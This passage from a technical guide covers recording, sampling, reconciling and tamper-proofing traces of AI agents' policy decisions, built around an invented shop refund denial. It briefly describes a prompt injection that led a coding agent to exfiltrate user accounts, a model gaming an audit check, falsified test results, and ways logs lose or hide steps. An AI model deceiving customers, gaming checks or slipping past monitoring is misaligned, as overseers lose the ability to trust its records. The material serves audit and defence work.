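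Microsoft recommends placing the guardrail span under the operation it protects. The shop's policy check is now directly under the root. In Microsoft's layout, it could sit under an `execute_tool` span for a refund that never happened, and a reader would have to open the check to find that out.

Agent 365, a Microsoft service that collects agents' spans for security and administration tools, may drop guardrail spans. Microsoft states that the service accepts only spans with the operation names `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool`, `chat` and `output_messages`, and drops all others. Since `apply_guardrail` is not on that list, an operator that sends guardrail spans there should test whether they arrive.

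NVIDIA's *Span Reference* covers NeMo Guardrails, a library whose checks are called rails. Its default engine, LLMRails, writes an interaction log while it handles a request and reconstructs spans from that log after the request ends. The newer IORails, which NVIDIA still labels experimental, creates each span as the check runs. Reconstructed spans can be accurate, but they contain only what the engine logged, and if the program crashes during a request, the checks it had already run may leave no spans.

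Both engines give each rail its own span, with the rail's actions beneath it. When a rail uses a model as a judge, the model call appears under the action that made it, so a reader can tell the judge's call from the assistant's. IORails sets `rail.stop` to true when a rail blocks a request and omits the attribute when the rail lets it pass, so a search for `rail.stop = false` finds nothing even when requests have passed. IORails records the reason for a block only when content capture is on. For a blocked request, the output on the request span is the refusal message the customer received, and the span omits any text the model originally produced.

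IORails can also save time by starting the main model before the input rails have finished. The trace may then contain an answer to a message that a rail rejected. NVIDIA's request span has attributes that record whether the model or the input rails finished first and whether the rails rejected the message. An investigator should read them before reporting a fault.

The table compares what the formats offer.

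| Item | Kubernetes | Google Cloud | Microsoft | NVIDIA, IORails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Allow or deny | Type and code | Required | Marked only on a block |
| Ground | Name of the decisive rule | Reason and violated filters | Reason, category and severity | Reason, on a block with content capture |
| Policy version | None in the examples | Not listed | Optional | Not listed |
| Score | None; one example has "high" confidence | Not listed | Optional | Not listed |
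| Threshold | None | Not listed | No field | Not listed |
| Whether the check worked | `event.outcome` | `error.type` | No separate field | Error status on an exception |

None of them has a standard field for a classifier's threshold. OpenInference has a guardrail span type but, according to the monitoring company Dynatrace, no detailed standard attributes for it. An operator that uses classifiers has to add such fields when it sets up the check because, as Dynatrace also points out, later conversion can't restore data that the instrumentation discarded.

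### The refund denial in an Open Policy Agent log

A rule engine's decision log can hold more than any of these spans. Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine that evaluates rules written in the language Rego and can send a log entry for each decision to a server. The following table lists the fields in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, filled in for the refund denial. The shop's policy contains the rules `auto_refund_limit` and `late_return`, and all the values are invented.

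| Field | What it holds | Refund denial |
|---|---|---|
| `labels` | Which copy of the engine decided | `app: refund-policy` |
| `decision_id` | Identifier of the decision | `dec_5520` |
| `trace_id` | Identifier of the trace | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` |
| `span_id` | Identifier of the span | `c41f09d27a6be835` (span 7) |
| `bundles` | Packages of rules, with the revision of each | `refunds`, revision `r41` |
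| `path` | Which decision the program requested | `shop/refund/decision` |
| `query` | A free-form query, if the program sent one | Absent |
| `input` | The data that the program supplied | `issue_refund`, €480, 12 days since delivery |
| `result` | The decision returned | `allow: false`, `rule: auto_refund_limit`, `limit: 300` |
| `requested_by` | Address of the program that requested it | `10.0.4.17:52110` |
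| `request_context` | Request headers that the operator chose to keep | Absent |
| `timestamp` | Time of the decision | `2026-08-27T10:14:02.395Z` |
| `metrics` | Performance measurements | 0.4 ms for the evaluation |
| `ids` | Identifiers of rules that evaluated successfully | `auto_refund_limit` |
| `rule_labels` | Labels attached to those rules | Absent |
| `nd_builtin_cache` | Results of functions whose answers can vary | Absent |
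| `erased`, `masked` | Fields that masking removed or overwrote | Absent |
| `req_id` | A running number that links the engine's own logs | 88213 |

Open Policy Agent also returns the `decision_id` to the program that requested the decision. If the shop stores it on span 7, an investigator can get from the trace to the log entry and back. The `result` field can hold any structure the policy's author chooses. The shop's author included the rule and the limit, though a bare `false` would also have been valid. The `ids` field is a weaker substitute for naming the rule in `result`, because it lists every rule that applies without marking the decisive one.

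When a rule uses outside information, the `nd_builtin_cache` field stores each call that fetched it, along with the result. For example, the shop's policy could use Rego's `http.send` function to fetch a customer's fraud rating from another server. The rating might be different tomorrow, and the same rules with the same input could then lead to another decision. The stored result lets somebody replay the decision with the original rating.

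These results can be very large. When an entry with a cache exceeds the upload limit, Open Policy Agent removes the cache and sends the rest, and its documentation doesn't mention a marker showing the removal. The remaining entry looks complete, so an investigator may not notice the loss until she tries to replay a decision that depended on the missing data. Masking can also prevent a replay. If an operator masks the refund amount, nobody can recompute the block from the log, although the `masked` or `erased` field shows what is missing.

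### The Dutch standard for decision logs

An operator with several policy engines needs a common format for their decisions. Hofman, van der Meer and Trimpe propose one in *Authorization Decision Log* for logging whether a system allowed or denied a request, including requests between organisations. Logius, the Dutch government's digital services agency, publishes it as a draft standard, so it may still change. The format was not written for AI agents, but the refund check fits it well.

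The draft separates the component that makes a decision from the one that enforces it. Other components manage the rules and supply information. In the refund case, the policy engine makes the decision, the assistant's program enforces it, and the order service supplies the price and delivery date. A single application can fill all these roles, but separating them helps an investigator see which component a log entry comes from. The engine's entry records its decision, but not whether the program enforced it.

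Under the Dutch rules, every entry must have a trace-id, a span identifier, the type of decision, a timestamp and a status. The status may be Error only if the engine could not reach a decision, and a denial must not count as an error. In Kubernetes' example, by contrast, a check that ran properly and denied the call has the status ERROR. The Dutch rule is more useful to anyone who watches error counts, because otherwise a day of many correct denials looks the same as a day on which the engine kept crashing. However, the operator has to count denials separately.

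Hofman and colleagues require exactly one entry for each evaluation, even if the evaluation fails or the sampled flag in the `traceparent` header is off. The engine should store the entry safely before it returns the decision, so that a crash just afterward does not leave an action without a record. They discourage reusing a stored decision for a new request, but a program that does so should write a new entry for each use.

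The draft distinguishes reconstructing a decision, which means recovering everything that went into it, from replaying it, which means running the engine again on those inputs to check the outcome. It describes four levels of detail, which for the refund would work as follows:

- At level 1, the shop logs the request for €480 and the denial.
- At level 2, it adds the version of the rules.
- At level 3, it adds the information that the engine consulted, such as a response from the order service.
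- At level 4, it adds the engine's own version and configuration.

The draft does not recommend level 4 for every decision. Level 2 is enough for the refund limit, since the engine needed only the amount in the request and the number in the rule. A policy that depends on a fraud rating needs at least level 3. For a high-confidence replay, the draft also calls for recording any outside factors that affected the decision, such as the time or a random number.

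To keep entries small, the shop can store a reference to its rules, such as a version number, instead of a copy. The reference is useful only as long as the shop keeps that version of the rules. If the shop deletes revision `r41` from its repository after a year but keeps the log for five, then for four years the log will refer to rules that nobody can read. Hofman and colleagues therefore require organisations that rely on versioned sources to coordinate how long they keep the log and the sources.

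### Recomputing a rule and rerunning a classifier

Let a be the refund amount in euros and d the number of days since delivery. Revision `r41` of the shop's policy then says:

deny if a > 300 or d > 30; otherwise allow

With a = 480 and d = 12, the first condition is true and the second is false, so the policy denies the refund. Anyone with the rules and the input can get the same result without the shop's computer or cooperation.

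They can also work out what would have changed the result. The rule would have allowed a refund of €300, but it would have denied €480 whatever the delivery date. The amount alone therefore explains the denial. The reply to the customer was false on two counts, because the window had not passed and even a delivery on the previous day would not have got her the refund. This follows from the text of the rule, so nobody has to test individual delivery dates.

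This works as long as the record identifies the right version of the rules and contains all the input, including any results from outside. If hundreds of rules refer to one another, the explanation may be long, but a program can still recompute the outcome. The explanation doesn't cover why the shop chose €300 or applied the limit to valid returns. Whoever wrote the policy would have to explain that.

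A classifier's decision has a part that works the same way. Let s = g(x) be the score that classifier g gives to text x, and let t be the threshold:

block if s ≥ t; otherwise allow

If a reply scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.80, the reader can see why that score led to a block, and that a threshold of 0.85 would have let the reply through. She can't see why the text scored 0.83. The function g may consist of many millions of numbers learned in training, none of which corresponds to a condition such as "a > 300".

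An operator that kept the same version of the classifier can rerun it and will usually get the same or nearly the same score, which confirms the record but doesn't explain the score. The operator can also delete a word and see the score drop to 0.61, which shows that the word mattered in that sentence but not how the classifier would treat it elsewhere. Some simple classifiers are easier to explain because they add up a fixed weight for each word, so a reader can go through the sum term by term. Models used as judges are even harder to trace, because the same judge may give a different verdict on the same text the next time.

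### Records that mislead

Operators often log only denials, because allowed requests are far more numerous. Open Policy Agent lets them write rules that drop entries, and one of its examples drops every decision that allowed a certain kind of request. It can also cap the number of entries per second and discard any beyond the cap. If the shop drops allowed decisions and later finds a doubtful €280 refund, the missing log entry could mean either that the check allowed the refund or that it never ran. The shop also can't calculate what share of refunds it blocks.

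Allow decisions can go unrecorded even when nobody has chosen to leave them out. In NVIDIA's IORails, a program can run the checks on their own by calling `check()`, but the synchronous version of that function produces no spans. The gateway agentgateway adds a span for each call to an outside authorization or guardrail service, but a filter that drops the request's main span also drops these. The attributes it lists for these spans cover the type of check, the address and the HTTP status, with no separate field for the decision, so the operator also needs the policy service's own log.

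When a check breaks down, the program either blocks the action (failing closed) or lets it go ahead (failing open). Splunk recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks and accepts failing open for lower-stakes ones, such as checks on tone. If the record holds only "allow", a refund that went through while the engine was down looks like any other permitted refund. In the Kubernetes format, an outcome of `failure` would show that the check had broken down.

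Grafana Labs documents a monitoring service that can remove sensitive text from AI records before storing them. If the service can't load the operator's rules, it uses the last ones it loaded. If it has none, it fails closed, rejecting records of model output with the reason `redaction_unavailable`, so an operator can tell these rejections from the results of a rule. The fallback to earlier rules is another reason to store the policy version with each decision, since the check may not have applied the newest rules on file.

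New rules often run first in a test mode that records matches but blocks nothing. Redpanda's *Guardrail Policy Reference* explains that operators of its agent management system get this mode by setting a policy's action to "None". A count of matches would then include texts that reached the customer, and a reader could mistake these for blocked texts. With the guardrail records in Amazon's Bedrock service, a reader could make the opposite mistake and overlook a match. AWS's *GuardrailTrace* (2026) allows only INTERVENED and NONE as actions, and she might take NONE to mean that the guardrail found nothing. To rule out a match that had no effect, she has to check the separate assessments of the input and output. A field for the mode, with values such as "test" and "enforced", would prevent both mistakes.

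A recorded denial may also never have taken effect. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, a paper on their own company's governance product, stress that logging what a system does neither enforces a policy nor stops anything. The assistant's program has to act on the engine's answer, and a programming mistake can make it ignore a `deny` or start the tool before the answer arrives. The log entry for the refund would be the same whether or not the program made such a mistake. An `execute_tool` span for `issue_refund` in the trace would reveal the mistake, but the nine spans of the refund case contain none. The shop can confirm that no money left its account by checking its payment records for a €480 refund.

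## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

The shop can find out whether the €480 left its account because the payment service keeps its own records, which the assistant's program doesn't write. Most of the refund trace has no independent record to check it against. If the policy check's span were missing, the other eight spans would look the same, and no parent link would point to it. An operator therefore needs other ways to check that its traces contain every decision and that nobody has changed them.

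### How steps go missing

Some steps are recorded but in the wrong trace. Suppose the shop put large refunds in a queue for another program to process later. Each queued message would have to carry the trace context, as a web request does, or the later steps would end up in a separate trace. The same is true of anything an agent sends to a sub-agent or an MCP server. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds the context to messages between agents and restores it on receipt. Both the sending and the receiving span carry the message's identifier, so an investigator can match them even if the context didn't arrive. An operator can also search for policy checks that have no parent span. A check is normally part of a larger request, so one without a parent has probably lost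 its context.

Other steps never get a span because they happen in code without instrumentation. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command is enough to escape tracing inside the application. The trace shows that a tool ran the command, but not which programs the command started.

Instrumented programs can leave gaps too. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found one in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent three, the program rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the saved records looked complete.

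A program can also lose a span before it reaches storage. Finished spans wait in a buffer until the program sends them in batches. In OpenTelemetry's Go library, the buffer holds 2,048 spans by default (*batch_span_processor.go*). When the buffer is full, the library drops spans unless the developer has made the program wait. If a program handled 1,000,000 requests a day with nine spans each, it would produce about 104 spans per second. If the receiving end then stopped responding, the buffer would fill in about 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the library allows for a single export.

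Many operators send their spans through the Collector, an OpenTelemetry program that receives, processes and forwards them. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, the Collector's sending queue has a default size of 1,000, and the Collector stops retrying a failed export after 300 seconds. A crash can also empty the queue unless the operator has set it up to write to disk. The software company Elastic tells its customers to look for the message "sending queue is full", which appears in the Collector's own log and not in any trace, so an operator should keep that log too. If a disputed request at 10:14 has no trace, the investigator can then check the log to see whether the queue was full at that time.

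### Sampling at the start and at the end of a request

Operators also leave out some traces on purpose to save money. This is called sampling, and a rule determines which traces they keep. In OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a "sampled" trace is one the operator kept, but some engineers use the word for traces they discarded, so it helps to ask which they mean.

Head sampling applies the rule at the start of a request. The software usually calculates from the trace-id whether the trace is among those to keep, for example 1% of the total. Every service that does the same calculation gets the same answer, so the kept traces have no gaps. But the decision is made before anyone can know how the request will end. For model calls, OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that should be available to the sampler when the span begins: the operation, provider, requested model, server address and server port.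 None of them shows the outcome of a policy check.

Later services usually follow the first service's sampling choice. Under the default that OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends for most deployments, a service never keeps its spans for a request that arrives marked as unsampled. This applies even to a policy service that has just denied a refund. If the shop's public website accepted trace headers from outside, anybody could also keep their own requests out of the traces by sending a sampled flag of 0.

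Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after most or all of its spans have arrived, so the decision can depend on what happened. The sampler has to hold every trace in memory until then. Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling* lists defaults of a 30-second wait and 50,000 traces in memory, and requires all the spans of a trace to reach the same Collector instance. With those defaults, if an employee approves a refund an hour later, the sampler has already decided without the span that records the approval.

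When more traces arrive than fit in memory, the sampler drops the oldest ones without evaluating them, as SigNoz's *tail sampling* explains. An operator can also set a maximum trace size, and the sampler then drops any larger trace entirely. Long agent runs with stored prompts produce some of the largest traces, so this limit may remove the runs an investigator would most like to see. OpenTelemetry counts the traces dropped for their size.

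A popular tail-sampling rule keeps every trace that contains an error. It could miss the refund case, because all nine spans could have the status Unset. The shop needs a rule based on the policy check's decision.

### A day with 1,000,000 requests

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day. Its checks deny 0.2% of them, or 2,000, and wrongly allow 50, for example because the order service supplied the wrong price. These figures are invented.

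| Rule | Traces kept per day | Denials kept, of 2,000 | Wrongly allowed requests kept, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at random | 10,000 | About 20 | 0.5 on average |
| Every denial and 1% of the rest | About 11,980 | 2,000 | 0.5 on average |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 50 |

The random 1% is enough to estimate how many requests the checks deny. Over a month it would contain about 600 denials, give or take about 25. It is nearly useless for investigating a complaint, because the chance that the shop still has a particular customer's trace is 1 in 100.

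Keeping every denial solves this problem and takes about a fifth more storage, but it doesn't preserve the 50 requests a day that the checks wrongly allow. These look like ordinary permitted requests, so the sampler keeps 1% of them, or about one every two days. On 61% of days it keeps none (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), and the shop would need about six days of logs for a 95% chance of having at least one.

A better sampling rule wouldn't help much, because if the shop could recognize these requests as they happened, it would put the same test into its policy check and block them. The shop usually learns of the mistake only when an accountant finds a refund that doesn't match the returned goods, and by then the trace no longer exists.

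### When to keep every decision

Decision records, including those for allowed requests, therefore have to bypass sampling whenever somebody may ask about an individual case, wrong decisions look like right ones, or the operator wants to compare its decisions one by one with another record. The law may also require it, and OpenTelemetry lists regulation that prohibits dropping data as a reason not to sample. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against any sampling of language-model and agent calls. Keeping every call is simple and safe, but it may cost a large operator more than necessary. An operator that only wants to know about delays or average cost can sample without much harm.

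A separate, unsampled decision log takes less storage than full tracing. If each span or log entry takes roughly 1 kilobyte and each token roughly 4 bytes, the refund trace has 9 kilobytes of spans and another 27 kilobytes for the 6,680 input and output tokens of its three model calls. At 1,000,000 such requests a day, full tracing with text would take about 36 gigabytes a day, while a log with one entry for each of the three checks would take about 3 gigabytes.

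The shop could establish from the log alone which rule blocked the €480 and which version of the rule was in force, but not what notice the model received or what the customer read, so the false reply would be missing. The shop could reasonably log every decision, keep the full trace of every denial and a sample of the rest, and move the remaining traces to cheap storage for the few weeks in which most complaints arrive. Logging must not depend on the sampled flag, as the Dutch draft standard also requires.

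### Recording in the application, at a gateway and at the operating-system boundary

Even an unsampled decision log contains only the checks that ran and that the software reported. To find actions that bypassed a check, the operator needs a recorder separate from that check.

Instrumentation inside the application best captures what each operation means. It can record that a span was a policy check, which rule applied and which document the program retrieved. It misses whatever its developers didn't instrument.

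A gateway records every model or tool call that passes through it. Snowflake's gateway counts tokens and records policy outcomes itself instead of relying on the client's report, and it marks tool calls with statuses such as completed, error or denied by policy. A gateway can't record steps that stay inside the assistant's program, which in the refund case could include the guardrails and the policy check. It also misses any call that a developer sends straight to the provider with another access key. Every call depends on the gateway working, and its records take up storage. For a similar logging proxy combined with a record of processes and files, Dai and colleagues needed 1.08 times the storage of the agent records they were checking. In practice they used 2.78 times as much, because two of the agents rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

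The third place is the boundary between a program and the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or make a network connection. eBPF lets engineers run small, verified programs inside the kernel to record these events. Zheng and colleagues' system, AgentSight, also attaches to the software library that encrypts network traffic, where it can read prompts and replies as plain text. It links a reply to later events by tracking which process started which, applying a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching file names or commands.

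In one test, hidden instructions in a web page led a coding agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence in 521 events, which it merged into 37. On three ordinary programming tasks, it increased the running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. That average is a rough estimate, because the team ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, and a model's response time can vary by as much as the differences they measured, which were 0.3 to 4.4 seconds.

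In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) describe a system that combines application traces with operating system events, as does AgentSight, which they regard as the closest earlier work. They measured a portable recorder that takes snapshots at intervals instead of receiving every event. It added a median of 62.3% to the running time of their longest test and 408.8% to that of their shortest, which went from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds. Their tests only worked with files and started programs. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for a model, so the same recording work adds a smaller percentage to its running time. The figures therefore don't show that AgentSight is a hundred times more efficient.

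Snapshots also miss short-lived programs. Of 30 programs that ran for about 16 milliseconds, the recorder caught 18 when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds and none when it took one every 500 milliseconds. ExecWeave links a command in the trace to a running program only if exactly one program fits, but Wong and Chen showed that it may still link the command to the wrong program if the true one is missing from the snapshots and one similar program remains. They therefore label every such link as inferred and non-causal.

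| Place | What it records well | What it misses | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Policy checks, retrievals and the names of steps | Code without instrumentation, and programs that tools start | Depends on the library and the amount of text |
| Gateway | Model and tool calls from any program that uses it | Steps inside the program, and calls that go around it | Storage of 1.08 to 2.78 times the agent's own records, in the combined set-up of Dai and colleagues |
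| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made | Calculations inside a program, and events on other machines | 0.4% to 4.9% more time for AgentSight; 62.3% to 408.8% for ExecWeave's portable recorder |

For the shop, the gateway is the more useful addition. A program can compare €480 with €300 without opening a file or connection or starting a new process, so the operating system has nothing to record. The model and perhaps the order service run on other machines, so a local recorder can record only the connection to them. Recording at the operating-system boundary is much more useful for agents that write and run their own commands.

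### Why an outside record is stronger evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that a program's own log can't show that the program followed a policy. In the shop's case, the assistant issues two refunds on Monday, both approved by the policy check. On Tuesday it issues two more that the check approves, then a third that skips the check and that the program doesn't log. Tuesday's log has the same kinds of entries as the log of a day with only two refunds, so no method of reading it can justify the statement that the check approved every refund.

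The statement is easier to disprove than to support. One refund disproves it if the payment service recorded the payment and a complete decision log contains no approval for it. To support the statement, the shop needs an independent record that would have shown any unapproved refund. The proof depends on the independent party recording accurately and on the audited team being unable to change that party's records.

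Dai and colleagues tested how much difference an outside record makes. They first had language models read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, but no person checked the verdicts on this property.

The researchers then removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 agent records. The best-balanced model reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The team also compared records mechanically with a ledger kept outside the agent. On a new set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. These were coding tasks of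 at most seven minutes, so the rates may not carry over to a shop's assistant. The result also depended on ensuring that the agents could reach the model only through the logging proxy.

An outside record can still contain false information if the data was falsified before it was recorded. In 14 further runs, the researchers made the agent's program change any failing software test result to a pass before the model saw it. The record of model traffic contained the false result, but the record of processes contained the test program's own exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to rewrite. This is a good reason to record the effects of tools as well as the conversation with the model.

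Whether a record counts as "outside" depends on who controls the recorder. If the team that runs the assistant also has the gateway's administrator password, it can change both records. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that all of them matched their ledger exactly.

### Reconciliation tests

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events to find what is missing from each. An operator can start by adding up the input and output tokens on its model-call spans and comparing the totals with its provider's bill. The refund case should add 6,520 input tokens and 160 output tokens to the day's totals. If the operator samples its traces, it has to count the tokens before the sampler drops any.

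If the bill is higher than the total from the spans, some spans were probably lost or some programs lack instrumentation. When Snowflake made this comparison early on, it could not account for nearly 50% of its AI spending. If the bill is lower, some spans may be duplicates, or the bill may be wrong. Snowflake also found a billing error and got a refund. Snowflake sells a tool for this comparison, but it can be done with only the spans and an invoice. Cached tokens, which the provider has stored from an earlier call and often charges at a lower rate, can cause false alarms. OpenTelemetry includes them in the input count, so the operator has to include them in the bill's count too.

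Totals reveal large gaps but not individual missing calls. If all 1,000,000 requests resembled the refund case, the day's input would be 6.52 billion tokens, and 50 missing calls of 2,720 tokens each would change it by only 0.002%. To find those calls, the operator has to match records one by one using the response identifier, which is possible only if the provider makes its records available.

Comparing tool spans with the tools' effects is more useful for decisions. For each of the day's refunds in the payment service, the shop looks for an `issue_refund` span and an earlier approval, both for the same order and amount. It then looks for a refund in the payment service to match every span marked successful. A refund without a span means that the span was lost or that something issued the refund outside the recorded path. A span without a refund may be a failed transfer or a false entry.

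Each span must serve as evidence only once. Dai and colleagues gave a model their rules and asked it to get false entries past the check. It succeeded in all 35 attempts in which it repeated a genuine sentence, because the check tested only whether that sentence had occurred. A shop with the same weakness would accept one span as evidence for two payments of €240. The payment reference should therefore include an identifier from the trace.

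Even a clear mismatch between records may not show what caused it. In a constructed example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. Either the agent or a person with access to the account may have sent the fourth. Zhao and colleagues would report the question as undecidable and name the record that would settle it, here the gateway's identifier for the sending program.

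The shop can test the recording itself by sending a €480 refund request from a test account at random times and looking for the expected denial in the decision log. If it sends 300 requests and finds all 300 denials, it can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of such entries go missing, because at a loss rate of 1% the chance of finding them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 1,000,000 requests a day, a loss rate just under 1% would still affect nearly 10,000 requests a day. The calculation assumes that losses are random, so the tests should cover the busiest hours and every route that a real request can take.

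The tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues can also plant faults, such as a dropped message between agents or a tool that times out, so operators can check whether their traces would reveal such faults. Zhao and colleagues propose a harder test for auditors but have not yet run it. In this test, somebody plants known violations, deletes some of the records, signs the shortened log again and scores the auditors' verdicts.

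### Hash chains and append-only storage

Reconciliation finds missing or false entries. A hash chain is for a different problem, which is that somebody may change the log afterwards. Even a small change to a text produces a different hash, or fingerprint. The chain in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions, works as follows:

1. The software writes the fields of a new entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same text, m.
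2. It calculates the entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ).
3. It stores the number and both hashes with the entry.
4. To verify the log, a checker starts at the first entry, recalculates every hash and reports the first one that doesn't match, or any gap in the numbers.

Here are three entries around the refund denial, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

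| Number | Decision | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5519 | Allow, €45 | `7c1e` | `a90b` |
| 5520 | Deny, €480 | `a90b` | `3f72` |
| 5521 | Allow, €120 | `3f72` | `d418` |

Suppose an employee changes "Deny" to "Allow" in entry 5520. The checker calculates `b6c5` instead of `3f72` and reports a break. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with `b6c5`, entry 5521 no longer matches, because it still contains `3f72`. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate the hash of every later entry too.

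Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will verify. Cutting off the end is even easier. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log cut off after entry 5519 looks like one that never had more entries. The operator therefore has to give the latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals to a party outside its control, such as a timestamping service, a public log or a second organisation. Even if it does this every hour, an insider can still rewrite the entries added since the last handover.

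Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted, often until a set date. It prevents alterations that a hash chain would only reveal. But if the operator also runs the storage, outsiders still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

Operators sometimes have to delete personal data from a log. *aiAuthZ* calculates the hashes from fingerprints of the sensitive text instead of the text itself, so the operator can later erase the text without invalidating the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that deleting whole entries is harder, because the operator then has to keep enough of the old hashes to check the remaining entries.

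Neither technique protects against false entries or entries that never reach the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an audit ledger silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder built to reveal tampering, but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's record, then made the agent's program leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check, but the outside ledger exposed the error in each.

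The shop can make it harder to omit entries from the decision log by having the payment service refuse any refund without a logged approval for that order and amount. A missing entry would then stop the payment, and somebody would notice it the same day. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar check for email, in which a mail gateway looks for a valid approval before it delivers a message.

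## Deciding which prompts to store, and protecting them

The decision log leaves out the false sentence about the 30-day window, so the shop can show that sentence only if it kept the text of the third model call. That text may also include the customer's address, a remark about her health, or a card number she gave without being asked. The shop has to decide how much text to keep and who may read it before it knows which conversations will lead to a dispute.

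### What ends up in a trace

A trace can contain the customer's message and whatever the assistant's program fetches for her. If `lookup_order` returned the whole order record instead of only the price and delivery date, her name and phone number would go into the tool result and then into the input of every later model call. A retrieval step that searches old support tickets could put another customer's complaint into her trace. A search by the other customer's number wouldn't find it, so the shop could miss the complaint when it has to delete everything it holds about him.

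Tool arguments can contain secrets. If a coding agent reads a configuration file and copies a database password into a command, the span for that command contains the password. Error messages can also expose secrets because they often quote the value that caused the error, and the setting that turns off content capture may not cover them. OpenAI's *Run Config*, part of the reference for its Agents SDK (a library for building agents), gives the inputs and outputs of tools and models as examples of what the sensitive-data setting removes, but doesn't mention error text. If the program passes the error to the model so that it can try again, the error also becomes part of the next prompt.

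Developers also attach their own labels to traces, such as a customer group or a web route. Cloudflare, whose platform runs and traces agents, warns against putting credentials or user input in these labels. Turning off content capture doesn't remove the labels, because they are separate from the recorded messages.

### How often people disclose personal data

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to label 1,242,109 messages from chat histories donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information, much of it about everyday matters such as work, education and habits. Account credentials made up 1.87% of the flagged messages and personal identifiers another 2.00%, which together is about 1.3% of all messages.

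Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied 300 regular users in the United States and four European countries, and found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The 22% is more comparable than the 35% to Zaman and Garimella's 34.5%, which is a share of single messages. Different definitions may explain part of the gap between 22% and 34.5%, since Karnam and colleagues used the categories of EU data protection law, while Zaman and Garimella also counted lifestyle and mood. Both teams used a model to label the data. When people checked a sample of 262 turns, the labels for personal data were right 79% of the time, so the true rate could differ noticeably from 22%.

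*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit health information in 21.31% of about 179,000 ChatGPT conversations, again according to a classifier. This figure includes more than symptoms and diagnoses, and the largest group of disclosures was background details about the person. Direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, appeared in 632 conversations, or about 0.35%.

These rates don't transfer directly to a shop, because people tell a general assistant things they wouldn't tell a returns desk, and a returns desk receives more order numbers and addresses. But the rates give a rough idea of how often the rare, dangerous items might occur. If the shop's customers typed identifiers and credentials at the rate Zaman and Garimella measured, 1,000,000 one-message requests a day would include about 13,400 messages containing them.

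### The exposed DeepSeek database

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz checked which of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's machines were reachable from the internet. Unusual open ports at two addresses led to a ClickHouse database, a type that many companies use for logs. It had no password, so anyone who found it could query it from a web page. One table, named `log_stream`, had more than a million entries, the oldest from 6 January.

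One column was called `span_name` and referred to DeepSeek's internal services. Others held chat messages, access keys and details of the company's servers in plain text. Wiz looked at what the database contained but ran no queries more intrusive than that. It reported the problem to DeepSeek, which promptly closed off access, and published its findings on 29 January. It isn't publicly known whether anyone else had copied the data by then.

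The database held DeepSeek's operating logs, so the chats in it were a second copy that any protection around the chat service did not cover. The access keys made the exposure worse, because a copied key keeps working until its owner replaces it, even after the log is closed. According to Wiz, the open access also gave full control over the database, so an intruder could have altered the records as well as read them.

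### Three options for storing text

OpenTelemetry describes three options for the text of model calls. Their effects on the refund case are as follows.

| Option | Finding the fault | Access | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store no text (the default) | The shop sees the steps, times and token counts, but not the false sentence | Engineers can open traces without reading conversations | Only identifiers, labels and error messages remain to delete |
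| Store the text on the spans | The shop can read everything in one place | Anyone who can open the trace can read the conversation | The shop has to find every span that contains a copy |
| Store the text elsewhere, with a reference on the span | The shop needs a second lookup, which fails if the text is gone | The text can have its own, stricter permissions | The shop can delete the text and keep the span |

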